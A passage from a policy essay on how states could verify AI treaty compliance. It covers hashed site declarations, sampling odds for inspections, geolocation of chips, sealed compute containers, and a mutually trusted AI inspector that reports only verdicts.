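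The plan would also have required many inspectors. The US State Department's secret 1962 *Report of the Inspection Study Group* found that most of them would be needed to stop a country from moving weapons out of the chosen zone. Guarding every zone's boundary would have taken far too many people, so the study recommended guarding only the chosen zone. It suggested stopping traffic out of that zone for a few hours while inspectors arrived. It also warned that a country might draw the zone boundaries to its own advantage.

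The superpowers never tried the plan. Governments could apply it to data centers without new technology, but the transport problem would remain, and files move faster than physical objects. A company could send a training run's files out of the chosen zone before the inspectors arrived, and the inspectors would find the chips answering customers' questions. To catch this, the inspectors would need a record of the chips' earlier work that the company could no longer change.

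### A list that its owner cannot change

A cryptographic commitment can fix such a record without revealing it. Glaser and Philippe proposed one for nuclear warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). The following year, Philippe and colleagues designed one for the list of sites that North Korea was refusing to give the United States.

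Their scheme uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts that share one. A state with 20 data centers could use it as follows:

1. It writes an entry for each site, giving the location, the chips and their current work.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry, using a different one every time, and keeps these numbers secret.
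3. It runs each entry, together with its random number, through the hash function and publishes the 20 codes in a numbered list.
4. The rival picks some of the codes, for example by drawing five numbers at random.
5. The state hands over those five entries and their random numbers. The rival recalculates the codes and checks that they match the published ones.
6. Inspectors visit the five sites to see whether the entries are true.

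The state cannot rewrite an entry after learning which ones the rival picked, because any change would produce a different code. The other 15 entries stay hidden.

Without the random numbers, the codes would hide almost nothing. If an entry consisted only of a site's coordinates to the nearest minute, a rival could run every possible location through the same function and look for matches. A rectangle around North Korea contains 151,200 such points, and a laptop could test them all in less than a second. Adding details that the rival could also guess would not help much. Ten types of site and 100 possible sizes would bring the total to about 150 million combinations, which might take a few minutes to test. A random number of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a rival without that number could not confirm even a correct guess about the location.

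Philippe and colleagues also hide the number of sites. They give every point on the map an entry, including the empty ones, and combine the entries' codes in pairs until a single code represents the whole country. North Korean diplomats could bring that code to a meeting on a piece of paper. To open an entry later, they would supply its contents and 18 other codes that link it to the published code. Entries can also have layers, so the diplomats could reveal a site's location and type first and its inventory only shortly before an inspection.

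The United States can also use the map to ask about a place it suspects. North Korea would open the entry for that point. If the entry shows a site, inspectors can visit it later as planned, but if the entry is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection. North Korea learns something from each question about what American intelligence knows, and each answer may confirm a suspicion that the Americans could not have confirmed themselves. An agreement would have to limit the number of questions, or a rival could use them to search for targets.

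Random picks work better from a numbered list of sites than from a set of 151,200 points, because a country with 150 sites would have one at only about one point in a thousand. Philippe and colleagues expect that random picks would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites the Americans already know. Suppose a rival already knows 12 of 20 sites. A random draw of five will reveal two new ones on average. If the owner chooses the five, it can avoid revealing any new ones, but it can also avoid any site where it is cheating.

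A commitment proves that a state has not changed its declaration, but not that the declaration was true. The state must also store the complete list and all the random numbers, and a spy who copied that file could read the whole declaration. The method suits bunkers better than training runs, since a data center's entry may be out of date within weeks. The state could publish new codes every month. Philippe and colleagues suggest that it sign each set together with the previous one, so that it could not disown its earlier declarations.

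The mathematics is well established, but its use in arms control has only been proposed. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggest that a state could apply it to missile silos without another government's agreement. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration, use a public random number generator to select a silo, and show through commercial satellite imagery that it was empty. The demonstration is comparatively safe because a rival already knows where the silos are. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment to test the idea.

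They also suggest placing metal containers or radar reflectors outside a nuclear weapons store, so that satellite images would show if anyone moved them to take weapons out. A state might similarly show that a data center was idle by disconnecting its power supply in view of satellites. Either measure would reassure a rival about a site it already knew about without revealing what was inside.

### How many entries should a state open?

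The more entries a state opens, the better the chance of catching a violation and the longer the list of targets. Let *N* be the number of sites on the list, *m* the number in violation and *k* the number opened at random. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* sites from *N*, and C(*N* − *m*, *k*) of these miss every violation. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*).

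This assumes that inspectors always recognize a violation at a site they visit. For a list of 20 sites, the formula gives these results:

| Sites opened | One site in violation | Two sites in violation | Five sites in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 19 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The column for one violation is discouraging for AI, because a state that wanted to train a decisive model in secret might well do it at a single site. The chance of catching the violation would then equal the share of sites the state opens, so a rival that wants a 95% chance has to see 19 of the 20.

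Opening sites at random works much better against violations at many sites. If a state has 200 sites and is cheating at 20 of them, opening 20 at random gives about an 89% chance of finding at least one violation and exposes only a tenth of the list. This could matter if developers learn to spread a training run over many small data centers. Those centers would be harder to find from above, but a forbidden run would leave evidence at many of them, so inspectors would need to open only a few.

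The rival may not need to be 95% sure. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, honesty was worthwhile only if inspectors detected at least 44% of failed attempts. Opening five of 20 sites would just meet that threshold if cheating required two sites. If cheating required only one, the state would have to open nine.

The state could also open its sites in several rounds. Three independent draws of five sites, each from the full list of 20, give about an 83% chance of catching a state that is cheating at two. Some sites come up more than once, so the draws expose between 11 and 12 on average. A single draw of 12 would do slightly better, at 85%. If inspectors never returned to the same site, three rounds would raise the chance to 95% but expose 15 sites, and the state would know that it could safely cheat at any site already visited. Allowing repeat visits removes that assurance,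 though it lowers the chance of catching a violation that stays at the same sites.

### Sites that are not on the list

If inspectors open entries on the list at random, a cheating state has a strong reason to leave its most important site off the list. Inspectors could then open every entry and find nothing wrong.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of AI agreements that rely on controlling chips. Satellites may miss data centers smaller than about 10 megawatts. The sites Epoch has identified contain only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch was looking for large sites and a government could find more. If future models need fewer chips, a forbidden run could happen in an ordinary-looking building.

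Totals are more useful when combined with a committed list. If factory records show that a state received a million chips, and the entries on its list add up to a million, few chips are left for a secret site. The state might prove the sum without opening any entries by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes combining such proofs with commitments to track warheads.

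The state could still lie about which building the chips were in, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The sum also depends on good records of chips made before the agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips have no known owner. A state could start building this combination now by recording new chips as they leave the factory, but untracked chips would take years to become obsolete.

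### Chips that report roughly where they are

Timed exchanges between a chip and distant servers could confirm part of a declaration. Each server sends a challenge that only the chip can answer, using its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the server.

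A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the real distance is probably less than 1,000 kilometers, but a radio link can be faster than fiber, so only the larger figure is certain. Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, because each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the radius. A chip can seem nearer than it is only if someone has copied its key into a machine closer to the server.

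Several servers in different directions can narrow down the area, though perhaps only to a region rather than a building. That could be enough to show that a chip is in the declared country, but it would be too vague for a missile strike. However, Harack and colleagues describe the accuracy as configurable, and a server close to the chip gives a much smaller circle than a distant one. An owner that wanted to keep the exact location secret would need a say in where the servers were placed.

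A state also has to trust the chip, which is difficult if a company in the rival's country made it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Four of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include kill switches for chips. A buyer might reasonably fear that a rival able to check the location of the buyer's chips could also turn them off, and would then have little need for a target list.

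Letting the owner control any licenses that its chips need to run at full power could reduce that fear. Harack and colleagues note that the owner could issue these itself while the verifier watched. The location check was not ready in 2025, because chips could not yet protect their keys from a determined government.

### Monitored chips in a hidden place

Harack and colleagues also propose the reverse arrangement, mainly for armed forces, in which the verifier knows what the chips are doing but not where they are. Both sides would inspect a small data center inside a standard shipping container, install monitoring devices and seal it. The owner could then move it anywhere. The devices would keep reporting through a network run by the owner to disguise the container's position. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

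The monitoring data might still give away the location, for example if a sensor picked up sounds or electromagnetic signals peculiar to one place. Shielding and less precise sensors would help but might not be enough. If chips broke, the owner would have to leave them broken or take the container back to be opened. Armed forces might also refuse such close monitoring of their most sensitive work. Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative.

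Containers are also poorly suited to a frontier training run. If each held 500 chips, a run on 100,000 chips would need 200 containers. Parked together, they would be as conspicuous as an ordinary data center. If the owner scattered them around the country, the chips would have to exchange data over much slower connections.

Harack and colleagues suggest that states might train models only in large, well-known data centers and use containers only to run finished ones. A state that broke the agreement would expose its training sites to attack, while its rivals could expect to keep at least some of the AI that their own forces used. That would weaken the case for striking first. But the arrangement protects only the AI that a state already has, and an attacker could still find the data center hosting the decisive training run.

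A limit on connections could make hidden chips less alarming. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to users but not the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors would have to see and monitor the equipment, but they would not need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical designs. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train over slow links.

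### An inspector that reports only a verdict

An AI system might eventually do much of the inspection. Two governments would agree on a model, check that it had no hidden instructions and run it on a sealed computer. It could read code, training records and even staff messages that neither government would show a foreign inspector. It would report only whether the work complied with the agreement, and the computer would delete everything else. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI could verify complex properties of a program without leaking sensitive information, but they say this depends on favorable developments in AI.

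One verdict reveals very little, but the answers to five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one site among 20, because they have 32 possible combinations. The governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. Harack and colleagues describe a similar danger in a proposal to check a declaration about a power grid. Software would compare the state's secret data with the rival's estimates and report whether they matched. The rival could design its estimates so that the answers revealed more than the state intended, and the state might learn from the exchange how much the rival's spies knew.

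The AI inspector can also be wrong. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, and the AI catches 90% of cheats but also accuses 2% of honest states. After an accusation, the chance that the state is cheating is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.019), or about 70%. About three in ten accusations would be false, and a verdict alone would not help either government identify them.

The rival would then demand the details that the design was supposed to protect. An honest state would have to open its records when its rival was most afraid and most likely to use them for an attack. The governments could agree on smaller steps, such as a second test by a different AI or a visit by neutral inspectors to a single site, but they would have to do so before anyone made an accusation, because afterward each side would suspect the other's reasons for proposing them.

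The technology needed for this is not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of testing AI models was still in its early stages, and that existing chips might not be secure enough against a capable state. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that, without substantial further research, states could probably get around monitoring devices in or attached to chips, but that whistleblower programs and interviews could start with much less preparation.
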